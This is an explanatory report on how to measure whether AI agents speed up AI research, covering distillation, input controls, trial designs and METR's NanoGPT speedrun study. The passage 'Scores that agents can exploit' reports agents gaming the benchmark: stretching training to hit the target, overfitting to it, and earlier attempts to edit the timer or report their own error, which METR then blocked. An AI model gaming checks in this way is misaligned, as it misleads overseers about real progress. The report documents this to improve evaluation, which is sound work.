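As with DistilBERT, distillation can make a developer look much more efficient than it is, because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that this may distort its efficiency estimates.

Kimi K2.5 shows how large the apparent gain can be. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI.

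| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Training compute, in operations | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| ECI score | 150.0 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less compute. At the slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural log of compute, that should lower its score by 6.5 × ln 11.4, or about 16 points. Its score is only about 2 points lower, so the 14-point difference looks like an efficiency gain of e^(14/6.5), or almost ninefold, in under six months.

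Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation helped Kimi K2.5, but if, for illustration, it alone had cut the compute the model needed by a factor of three, all other improvements would account for slightly less than threefold. The ninefold figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative and the error ranges of the two models' scores overlap. The same calculation makes Kimi K2.5 almost a hundred times as efficient as xAI's Grok 4, whose estimated compute of 5 × 10^26 operations is equally speculative.

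Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but that a tenfold reduction is doubtful. The reduction can be much larger for particular skills. The smallest Qwen2.5 model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 84% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 34% against R1's 72%. The MATH score alone would therefore greatly overstate how much of R1's ability the small model had acquired.

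Distillation can require little data. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters would need roughly 2 × 10^22 operations to generate 100 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Adding this to the student's compute would therefore correct almost nothing. Most of the inherited compute went into training the stronger model, and adding all of that would overcorrect, because the student acquires only some of the stronger model's abilities.

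How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI research institute, who says the technique is widespread and such accusations aim to hold China back. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its count of exchanges, even if accurate, would not measure how much their models improved. *Kimi K3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects about a later Moonshot model, argues that distillation from closed American models contributed at most a relatively small part of the model's performance.

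In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. At the slope above, 8 points correspond to about 3.4 times the effective compute. Distillation, copied methods and independent research could all keep the gap that small.

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some of the apparent efficiency of open models may therefore come from training data that closely resembles the public tests.

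Distillation can't explain all of the rapid progress in efficiency. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Frontier developers also have no stronger outside model to learn from, although they can distil their own. Ho thinks OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5, in which case o3's own training compute would understate the total compute used to produce it.

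## How would one test whether AI-assisted gains survive input controls?

Suppose a laboratory's models begin to improve faster after its researchers adopt AI agents, but over the same period the laboratory also buys more chips, pays for more data and spends more on running the agents. To find out what AI assistance contributed, an analyst needs input controls, which hold inputs constant, by experiment or by statistics, to avoid counting their growth as a research gain. The result depends heavily on which inputs the analyst holds constant.

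### Three measures of a speed-up

A claim that AI has sped up progress can refer to any of three quantities. The table's last column gives results for an invented laboratory.

| Quantity | Question | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Total change in the pace of progress | How soon will more capable models arrive? | 2.0 times |
| Change at equal training and experiment compute | Does the laboratory get more out of the same training runs and experiments? | 1.4 times |
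| Change at equal compute, data and spending on AI labour | Has research become more productive, or does the laboratory only buy more of everything? | 1.1 times |

A government preparing for more capable models needs the total change, because it has the same short time to prepare whether research or chip purchases brought the models forward. An investor who expects the supply of chips to level off would look at the change with training and experiment compute held equal. But the factor of 1.4 still includes gains the laboratory paid for, such as those from running ten times as many agents. It also overstates the gain for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, where agents take chips away from experiments.

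If data and spending on AI labour are also held constant, the remaining gain is a factor of 1.1. This can come from agents that are more capable or cheaper to run, or from researchers who use them better. The rest of the gain at equal compute came from buying more data and AI labour, and would stop growing if the budget stopped growing.

One person could therefore truthfully report that this laboratory's progress had doubled, and another that very little of the gain survived input controls. Hiring more researchers can also raise all three quantities, and none of them accounts for this.

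### Subtracting compute, data and research effort

Cunningham and colleagues estimated a slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. An earlier example, which serves as year one here, used that slope to split a 15-point rise into 9 points from fourfold growth in training compute and a residual of 6. In a hypothetical later year, after researchers have adopted AI agents, the best score rises by 22 points while training compute grows eightfold.

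| | Year one | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best ECI score | 15 | 22 | +7 |
| Points from training compute | 9.0 | 13.5 | +4.5 |
| Residual | 6.0 | 8.5 | +2.5 |
| Points from purchased data (assumed) | 1.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |
| Remainder | 4.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |

Training compute accounts for 13.5 points of progress (6.5 × ln 8) in the later year. Progress is 7 points a year faster, and 2.5 of those points remain after controlling for training compute. This corresponds to the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency rising from about 2.5-fold to 3.7-fold.

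The data contribution is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable way to convert spending on data into ECI points. If purchased data added 1.5 points in the first year and 3 in the later year, the rise left after input controls shrinks to one point.

Even that point may have nothing to do with AI, because the laboratory may also have hired more researchers and run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose the laboratory spends equal amounts on researchers and experiments, its staff doubles every year, and its experiment compute grows as fast as its training compute. Research effort, excluding AI labour, then grows by a factor of √(2 × 4), or about 2.8, in year one and √(2 × 8), or 4, in the later year, which is a third faster on a logarithmic scale.

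If efficiency responded to research effort as it did in year one, the remainder should also be a third larger, or 6 points instead of 4.5. It is only 5.5, so the additional people and experiments more than account for the rise, leaving none of it to credit to AI. If experiment compute had kept growing fourfold, the expected remainder would have stayed at 4.5 points, and AI could have been responsible for the extra point.

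This last step assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate. After a sudden increase in staff or chips, efficiency growth would take time to catch up. Expecting 6 points in the later year may therefore be too much, and the test could miss a contribution from AI. The baseline also includes any help that AI gave in year one.

Research effort is also hard to measure. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, one set of estimates uses the number of people who have published in a field. A narrow definition of the field omits neighbouring fields that supply some of its ideas, while a broad one includes people whose work is irrelevant. Either error distorts the estimate whenever the number of people counted grows at a different rate from the number whose work is relevant.

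Small errors in the compute figures matter even more. If training compute had grown sixfold in the later year instead of eightfold, 4.4 points of the 7-point rise would survive the compute control instead of 2.5. With tenfold growth, only 1 point would survive. Cunningham and colleagues consider the available compute estimates for models since 2024 uncertain, so errors of this size are quite possible. The result also depends on the slope, b. With eightfold growth, the surviving rise is 7 − b × ln 2, which gives 3.5 points for a slope of 5 and nothing for a slope of about 10.

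### Controls that remove real gains

Adding more controls can make an estimate worse. Controlling for a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect, removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure will make the drug look ineffective.

Data can be a mediator between AI assistance and model performance. Suppose AI agents build a better text filter and a set of training environments, and these raise the next model's score by a point. An analyst who subtracts the whole effect of better data will subtract that point too, although it came from AI-assisted research. In the example above, the assumed 3 points should therefore include only the effect of data that the laboratory bought, such as demonstrations by outside experts. This distinction is hard to apply because researchers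 often use AI to filter or extend purchased data.

Compute can be a mediator too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that algorithmic improvements reduce the compute each experiment needs. Comparing years with equal numbers of experiments would remove this gain, but comparing years with equal experiment compute would keep it.

The result also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Suppose AI agents rewrite the low-level programs that run on the laboratory's chips, and the same chips then complete 1.5 times as many operations in a training run. At the slope above, this should raise the ECI by 6.5 × ln 1.5, or 2.6 points. An analyst who controls for the number of operations would attribute all of this gain to compute, although the laboratory bought no more chips. If the question is what AI-assisted research achieved, chip-hours are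 the better control, because they leave the 2.6 points in the residual.

A reasonable rule is to control for what the laboratory bought but not for what its research produced, though purchases can depend on research too. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. If AI assistance made the research productive enough to justify a larger chip order, the progress from those chips is part of AI's total effect but not of its effect at equal compute. That progress would disappear if chips became unavailable.

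The feedback can also start before AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment pays for most laboratory spending and depends on what investors expect. Investors may therefore pay for chips because they think AI will soon speed up research. Compute and AI use would then rise together, and an analyst with only yearly totals could easily credit AI with gains that came from the extra chips.

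### Other ways to credit AI by mistake

Research appears in a released model only after a delay. Suppose a laboratory gives its researchers a much better agent in March and releases a much better model in June. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that training runs can take three months or more, so most of the research behind the June model probably predates the agent. Someone comparing the two dates would wrongly credit the agent with those improvements. The agent's contribution might not appear until the next model, when the laboratory may also have more chips. A laboratory could avoid this problem by recording when its researchers found each improvement, but outsiders mostly see release dates.

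Benchmark scores can also be inflated, because AI agents can build many automatically scored training tasks, and some of these will resemble the public tests. Private tests would reveal some of this inflation.

Such tests would not show how widely useful the gain is. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A model could get much better at optimising code and solving well-defined problems without getting much better at managing a project or giving medical advice. This narrow gain would be real and might speed up AI research, but an analyst who measured it mostly with mathematical and programming tests would overestimate general progress.

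Scale-dependent improvements are a particularly difficult problem. In the worked example, part of the later year's residual might come from old methods that became more valuable as training compute grew.

Testing methods with small amounts of compute, the obvious response, may instead understate the gains from AI assistance. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson writes that research by his team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that is right, a test on small models could miss the most important discoveries made with AI's help.

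### Randomising people, AI and chips

Experiments avoid many of these problems by assigning AI help or extra chips at random, so a team's compute doesn't depend on how well its research was already going. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour.

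In a hypothetical trial, each team would have a month to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. The experimenters would randomly assign whether each team may use AI and how much chip time it gets.

| | 100 chip-hours | 400 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving without AI | 10% | 16% |
| Average saving with AI | 13% | 26% |

AI helps at both compute budgets, so its benefit survives the control for experiment compute. But the benefit grows with compute, from only 3 percentage points with 100 chip-hours to 10 with 400. In this example, AI also doesn't make up for a smaller budget, since the teams with AI and 100 chip-hours achieve less than the teams without AI that have 400. A trial that tested only one budget would show neither of these limits.

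The main difficulty is finding enough teams. If the results of equally equipped teams typically fall 50% above or below their average, a trial with ten teams in each group would estimate AI's effect with a margin of error of roughly 45 percentage points, so it could easily miss a 30% gain. Narrowing the margin to 15 points would take about 85 teams in each group, probably more than a single laboratory could provide. Having each team do several tasks, some with AI and some without, would reduce the number of teams needed, as long as they did not carry solutions from one task to the next.

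Teams in the same company also talk to each other. If the teams without AI copy improvements that AI-assisted teams have found, the measured effect of AI will be too small. And a month-long trial can't show how AI affects a research programme that takes a year.

### Comparing teams with and without AI

A simpler trial gives every team the same compute and varies only its access to AI. Chan and colleagues propose comparing human teams, AI systems working alone, and mixed teams on the same AI research tasks. They recommend specifying in advance how people and AI may interact, such as whether a person can take over part of a task or only review the result. Otherwise, a good result for mixed teams might come from human supervision, or from a person and an AI doing separate parts of the job.

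Such a trial measures research uplift at equal experiment compute, which is close to what most people mean when they ask whether AI speeds up research. The result applies only to the tasks and people in the trial. Chan and colleagues expect mixed human-AI teams to do better on long and ambiguous problems, and AI alone to do relatively well on clearly defined tasks that it can split into parts. Experts may benefit less than beginners, so the results should state the participants' skill level.

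A fair test of the change at equal spending would also need to give the teams without AI extra resources of equal value. If AI use costs $20,000 per team, the others could receive $20,000 worth of chip time or human help. The comparison would then show whether AI was a better purchase than the alternatives, rather than just better than no extra resources.

A study without a comparison group can show very little about the effects of AI. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute session in which twelve researchers worked on tasks with AI. Because nobody worked without it, the study could not separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure, unclear roles or unfamiliar working methods. It recommends longer studies at several organisations that vary the time available and the training people receive, and that compare individual AI tools, shared AI tools and no AI.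 It also recommends measuring the time spent combining and checking results, which a count of finished drafts would miss.

The best test may now be to compare a newer model with an older one, rather than with no AI. METR's developers were reluctant to give up their AI tools, and researchers at a leading laboratory would probably be too. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams its newest model a few weeks before everyone else. This would measure only the benefit of the newer model, but that is still useful. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of the productivity gains from extra capability, because existing productivity surveys do not show how much research effort grows when a model becomes slightly better.

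### Old and new models on the same task

AI agents are better experimental subjects than people in that a laboratory can run the same agent on a task many times. It can also give an old model and a new one identical tasks, tools and compute budgets. If the new model makes more progress, better AI can evidently get more out of the same experiments, at least on those tasks.

*TasteVal* (2026) applies this approach to the choice of experiments. The AI model being tested acts as the researcher, with 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. It decides what to test and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments. A model therefore can't do better just by coding faster, so the test is informative about a stage of research that may become the bottleneck once coding is fast.

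A test that fixes the compute used for experiments still omits the cost of running the agents. A new model that makes twice as much progress but costs ten times as much to run may be worse value. A complete comparison would report progress per dollar as well as per chip-hour.

Anyone running such a test would also have to acknowledge that the newer model may have taken far more compute to train. Its advantage shows that AI can make research more productive at equal experiment compute, but not that the laboratory could have produced such a capable assistant without buying more chips.

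*ComputeWise* (2026) reverses the design by fixing the result and measuring the time to reach it. A simulated chip replays recorded experiments to an AI agent, and the study compares the agent's time with that of a reference schedule. Agents kept the chips at least 90% busy in 24 runs, but 16 of those runs took at least 25% longer than the reference schedule. The tasks were selected because agents wasted time on them, so the study can't show how common such waste is. It does show that analysts should not treat busy chips as evidence of productive research.

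### Retraining old and new methods

Trials of people and agents cover short tasks. To cover years of research, a laboratory could train models with its old and new methods at several scales, using the same data throughout to exclude the effect of better text.

To test whether AI assistance helps, one would look for a change in the yearly gain from better methods. Suppose that, with training compute fixed at 10^20 operations, methods improved 2-fold a year before AI agents became useful and 3-fold a year afterwards. Growth in training compute could not explain the difference, because every model used the same amount. Growth in staff or experiments still could, so the laboratory would also need records of both.

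A record of how each improvement was found would also help show whether AI caused the gain. AI would be the likely explanation if AI agents proposed and tested most of the additional improvements with little supervision, but if people found them through a much larger programme of experiments, the gain might have happened without AI.

Chan and colleagues note that accurate efficiency estimates may require training models a company will never use. They suggest focusing on post-training to reduce the cost. This seems a good compromise, especially because reasoning training has produced many recent gains, but it would leave out improvements in pre-training. Keeping the data fixed would also hide AI's contribution to better data, so a second comparison should let each method use the data that researchers developed with it.

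### A cheaper question for managers

The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask managers the survey question mentioned earlier, about doubling their researchers, their compute, or both. The answers together are more informative than any single one.

Suppose a manager expects 1.33 times the progress from doubling either labour or compute alone, and twice the progress from doubling both. If the effects were independent, doubling both would give 1.33 × 1.33, or about 1.8 times the progress. The manager's estimate is higher because each input is more useful with more of the other. In the substitution formula introduced earlier, with equal weights, these estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which is low enough for compute to limit what additional labour can achieve.

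A laboratory could also ask how much progress the same team would make with last year's AI systems and this year's compute. Answers from managers who allocate chips and staff would be useful because these managers have seen projects succeed or fail with different amounts of each. Their answers would still be guesses, and people have misjudged AI's effect on their own work before. Asking the same questions before and after a team's compute budget changes would show how accurate the answers are.

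### Figures that outsiders lack

Without experiments, outsiders depend on statistics that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues have published a wish list of these statistics, and the items below matter most for input controls.

| Missing figure | What outsiders have | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | Uncertain estimates | To calculate the residual |
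| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Mostly total headcount | To measure growth in human research labour |
| Experiment compute, by research area and year | A few estimates of its share of computing costs | To measure growth in experiments |
| Research inference compute | Almost nothing | To measure growth in AI labour |
| Spending on data | Very few estimates | To subtract purchased data |
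| Total research spending, with a suitable price index | Compute spending for a few companies | To check the growth of all inputs together |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | No reliable overall measure | To estimate AI's contribution directly |

The choice of price index matters because chips become cheaper while wages generally do not. Suppose a laboratory splits its research budget equally between compute and wages and doubles that budget in a year. If the price of compute falls by 30% and wages rise by 5%, the laboratory can buy about 2.3 times as much research input. An analyst who used the unadjusted doubling would underestimate the growth in inputs and might attribute the difference to AI.

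Chan and colleagues would like companies to break down their compute use into pre-training, later training stages, evaluation, experiments, internal AI use and serving customers. Comparing internal use with customer use would help distinguish the automation of research from the company's general growth. They think this breakdown is fairly feasible, since companies already track their chips closely, but the figures are commercially sensitive. Many leading developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

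Chan and colleagues also propose reporting compute as a share of all research spending. This figure is easier to calculate and less sensitive, but more ambiguous, because the share rises both when AI takes over human work and when a company pays for a larger training run. For more sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published as industry totals. These totals would protect individual companies but hide the differences between laboratories that could help separate the effects of AI from those of compute.

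Companies have begun to publish more about their use of AI in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* lists figures from Anthropic on contributor productivity, AI's role in development and the resources used. OpenAI has reported similar figures, along with the pace of experiments and how often agents need human help on tasks of different lengths. These figures mostly describe how much researchers use AI and how much they produce, and don't include enough about compute, data and staff to repeat the subtraction above for a real laboratory.

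Two of the researchers behind the wish list, writing on METR's website, welcome the data laboratories released over the preceding six months but say many more useful facts remain unpublished. They describe their calibration as "very loose". Better figures would make it more precise, but Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate how much they have automated if they feared government intervention. Independent auditors could check the figures against computing logs and accounts.

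### What would count as survival or failure?

Researchers should decide how large a gain would matter before they see the results. Suppose the designers of a trial compare teams with and without AI, give both the same compute for training and experiments, and consider a gain below 10% too small to matter. The table shows three possible results.

| Output with AI divided by output without it | 95% interval | Conclusion |
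|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.50 | The gain survives |
| 1.02 | 0.97 to 1.07 | The gain fails to survive |
| 1.20 | 0.70 to 1.90 | The trial can't decide |

To show that a gain has failed to survive, a result must be precise enough to rule out a gain worth having. An interval from 0.70 to 1.90 is compatible with a large loss or with almost doubled output, so it is a reason to run a larger trial, though people often treat such an inconclusive result as a failure.

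Historical data need a stricter standard, because nobody assigned AI or compute at random. For a gain to survive, algorithmic efficiency at a fixed amount of training compute should improve faster than it did before AI help became useful, and by more than the additional staff and experiments would predict. The improvement should also appear in private tests and last for several generations of models. The gain would not survive if the faster improvement disappeared once the analyst used accurate figures for compute and staff, provided the analyst had not also controlled for the benefits of AI-assisted research itself.

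The worked example is inconclusive by this standard. With training compute growing eightfold, the remainder was half a point below the 6 points expected from research effort, so the gains appear to fail the test. If compute had grown sixfold and nothing else had changed, the remainder would be 7.4 points, well above the expected 6. Any conclusion about AI therefore depends on a compute estimate that outsiders can't check.

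A gain may also survive one control but not another. If AI raises research output at equal training and experiment compute, but the gain disappears at equal spending on AI labour, then AI labour is another useful input the laboratory can buy. The laboratory could keep speeding up research by running more agents, as long as it had the money and chips. If the gain remains at equal spending, each dollar produces more research, and some of the speed-up could continue even with a fixed budget.

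## What do AI agents achieve when budget, hardware and data are fixed?

An optimisation contest with strict rules controls inputs more fully than any comparison of past years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model, everyone uses the same text and chips, so nobody can win by buying more of either for the final run. If experimenters also record what each contestant spends on finding improvements, they can compare people and AI agents at equal cost. The speedrun's public history also gives a rough idea of how much human effort went into each stage, as METR (2026) points out.

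These conditions also remove much of what makes research difficult. The organisers have chosen the problem and the measure of success, a trial takes minutes, and agents don't have to show that a change works in a large model. So agents should do better here than in research as a whole.

### What a 1% speed-up costs people

METR (July 2026) proposed judging agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress than the humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The method requires an estimate of what human progress costs.

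Two prolific speedrun contributors told METR they had spent a total of 142 hours on six of their records, for a combined speed-up of 9.8%. That is about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six records. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

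The cost of a further 1% speed-up stayed surprisingly stable while the record fell from three minutes to about one and a half. Ideas usually get harder to find, and METR doubts that the cost would stay level for much longer. In the contest's first months, a 1% speed-up cost only about $200, because people mostly imported or adapted techniques that other researchers had already paid to develop.

The true human cost may be well above $2,500. One contributor spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record reported in the interviews. METR also left out the cost of chips, but this was only $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor for all their records, and one contributor said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

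### What agents found for $10,000

METR gave six AI models one run each, starting from record 78. This program, from March 2026, trains the model in about 86 seconds. A run could cost up to about $10,000 over five days, including the agent's inference and its experiments. Each agent had constant access to 32 Nvidia H100 chips for testing ideas. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

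Training times vary slightly from run to run, so when an agent keeps its best result, some of the apparent improvement is luck. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. After the reruns, none of the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 remained. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's estimate of the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% speed-up. The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending added roughly the same amount, so each extra dollar bought less.

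The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the ranking of the models is roughly the same in all three cases, but the two models swap places in the first row. Each model's curve also comes from a single run. METR's error bands reflect noise in the timings and don't include the chance that a second run would have produced a different idea. The study is reasonable evidence that these agents could not yet replace the human contestants, but weak evidence about which agent is better.

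Equal spending did not mean equal compute, because the contributors mostly worked on a single chip. METR thinks its setup encouraged agents to run wasteful experiments, but that cheaper experiments probably would not have raised the largest speed-up, because the agents were running out of improvements they could find.

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were good enough to adopt. The maintainer accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5% respectively. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's reorganisation of how the program loads text, which the model found by studying how long each training step took. Most of the other changes were adjustments to settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings.

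### Low-hanging apples

An agent that beats a person on a small budget might seem to need only more time, or more copies, to win on a large one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this may fail. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents pick faster but reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

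λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each finds the remaining apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and the agent can find 40 of them. Per $1,000, the human search rate r_H is 0.1 and the agent's rate r_A is 1, so the agent searches ten times as efficiently as the human.

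| Budget | Improvements found by people alone | Improvements found by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 25 |
| $2,000 | 18 | 35 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 40 |
| $10,000 | 63 | 40 |
| $20,000 | 86 | 40 |

The expenditure horizon is just over $5,000. At that level of spending, a second copy of the agent would add nothing because it would look for the same 40 improvements, whereas two people would find more improvements than one person would.

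A sensible laboratory would switch from the agent to people once another dollar buys the same progress from either, which happens well before the horizon. In this example, it happens after about $1,800. By then the agent has found 33 improvements. People would have needed about $4,050 to find as many, so the agent has saved the laboratory about $2,250, less than half the horizon. The saving matters less as the budget grows. With $20,000, the laboratory finds 89 improvements by using the agent first and 86 without it.

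If a stronger model can reach 60 improvements instead of its predecessor's 40, it quickly finds any of the extra 20 that people have missed, then stalls as its predecessor did. Cunningham and Shetty therefore predict that progress will jump with each new model, then return to the human rate. In theories where AI multiplies every researcher's output, the rate rises and stays higher. The two patterns may be hard to tell apart, because frequent releases would blend the jumps into a smooth trend, and human discoveries may give agents new things to optimise.

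Several results fit the apple-picking model. On RE-Bench, a 2024 test of AI research tasks, agents did better than people at small budgets but worse at larger ones. In the speedrun, two of the contributions made with AI systems gave speed-ups of about 1.2% and 0.9%, mostly by replacing slow operations with faster ones. Muon, a new procedure that a human contributor developed for updating a model's parameters, cut training time by 21%. Cunningham (2026) observes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents tend either to do a task at lower cost than people or to fail to do it at all.

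Agents can still find improvements that experts have missed. Cunningham and Shetty describe a project in March 2026 in which Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve his own training code, with about five minutes on one H100 chip for each trial. In two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20 that Karpathy had not found himself. Together, these made training a GPT-2-level model about 11% faster. One person had worked on that code, compared with dozens on the speedrun, so it probably had more easy improvements left.

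The value of this help is uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty, who created the model, put the contribution of early 2026 agents at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another. METR's best horizon of $3,300 corresponds to only 22 hours of labour at METR's assumed wage, though Record 78 already included some improvements made by agents, which should shorten the horizon. The model also leaves out the scarcity of compute for experiments and the help AI gives to people still doing the research, both of which matter in real laboratories.

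### Newer models and mixed teams

METR's July study did not include the strongest models of the summer, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* suggests that they could change the results. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives some idea of how. The company, which sells computing services, ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun focused on the optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's parameters. The agents started at a score of 3,290, and the human record is 2,600, where lower is better.

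| Model | Share of the gap to the human record closed in 24 hours | Share closed by the end of the run | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 28% | 34% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

The last two columns are misleading on their own because Fable 5 ran almost three times as long as Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 was already far ahead after 24 hours, so its lead isn't due only to extra time. A ranking can also depend heavily on the budget. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro led Opus 4.8 after a day but finished behind it.

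Another way to compare models is to fix the score and measure the resources needed to reach it. METR (2026) describes both approaches and notes that the second gives a finite answer only if the model can reach the chosen score. Fable 5 took no more than a day to pass the best score that Opus 4.8 reached in three days, so it was at least about three times as fast. GPT-5.5 never reached that score, so no such ratio exists for it.

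Fable 5's progress also fits the apple-picking model only partly. It made half of its total gain in the first day of a run of almost nine days, so its returns clearly diminished. But it kept improving, whereas the simplest version of the apple-picking model predicts a sudden stop. A stronger AI model may have more improvements within reach than it can make in a run of this length.

Prime Intellect's comparison holds agent time equal, but models differ in price and in how many experiments they run in an hour. It also shows only each model's best run, and some runs had not finished. The page doesn't give the cost of the human record, so readers can't calculate an expenditure horizon from the results.

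Agents worked alone in all of these tests, but most researchers use AI as an assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with a randomly assigned model, either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

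The task and the human hours were the same for both groups, so the extra gain comes from the newer model. But the 1.8 figure accounts only for human time. If Fable 5 cost more to run or used more experiments, the gain at equal spending would be smaller. The pilot also doesn't show how either group would have compared with people who had no AI.

Anthropic has reported a much larger change on a task in which its models speed up training code. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The task stayed the same, but these ratios don't account for the resources the models used. A 52-fold speed-up also requires an original program with that much room for improvement. Contestants had already made the speedrun program more than 30 times as fast by record 78, so a further 1% gain there may be harder to find than a large speed-up in unoptimised code. Anthropic's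 figures show rapid improvement at one kind of engineering, which is not the same as a 17-fold rise in research productivity.

### Scores that agents can exploit

Agents can also exploit a fixed score. In METR's runs, Opus 4.8 let training continue past its planned end and stopped it as soon as the error reached the target. GPT-5.5 stopped updating a large part of the model once the error was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer rejected both changes as brittle. He thought freezing part of a model late in training was a reasonable technique, but GPT-5.5 had fitted it too closely to this one target.

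Agents tried to cheat more directly in earlier versions of the task, so METR prevented them from editing the timer or reporting their own error, and added an automatic check that the model was untrained when the clock started. Without these protections, some of the measured progress could have been fake.

Another problem is that a model may have read about the contest's later records during training. METR first started some runs from record 12, set in November 2024. In one, Opus 4.7 proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from a later record. METR did not count those runs as evidence and started new ones from record 78, after checking that none of the models knew any later records.

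The starting point for such a test is difficult to choose. An old one makes agents look too good because they can reuse answers they have seen, while a recent one makes them look worse because it already includes other agents' work. A company may also have trained its model on the contest itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on NanoGPT, so METR suggests using several difficult problems instead of one.

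### Do small gains carry over to large models?

Even a real speed-up in a small model may be worth little to a leading laboratory. One reason is that the most valuable improvements may be *scale-dependent*, showing little benefit in a small trial. Still, a contest that uses a tiny model can produce a method that works at a much larger scale. Muon's inventor developed it on the speedrun, and it has since been used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

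The agents' discoveries look less likely to carry over to other models. The maintainer thought their adjusted settings would be "less useful for helping out on other models" than the design changes that people often contribute. Nobody has tested this by trying the agents' changes on larger models. Doing so would be a cheap and useful extension of the study.

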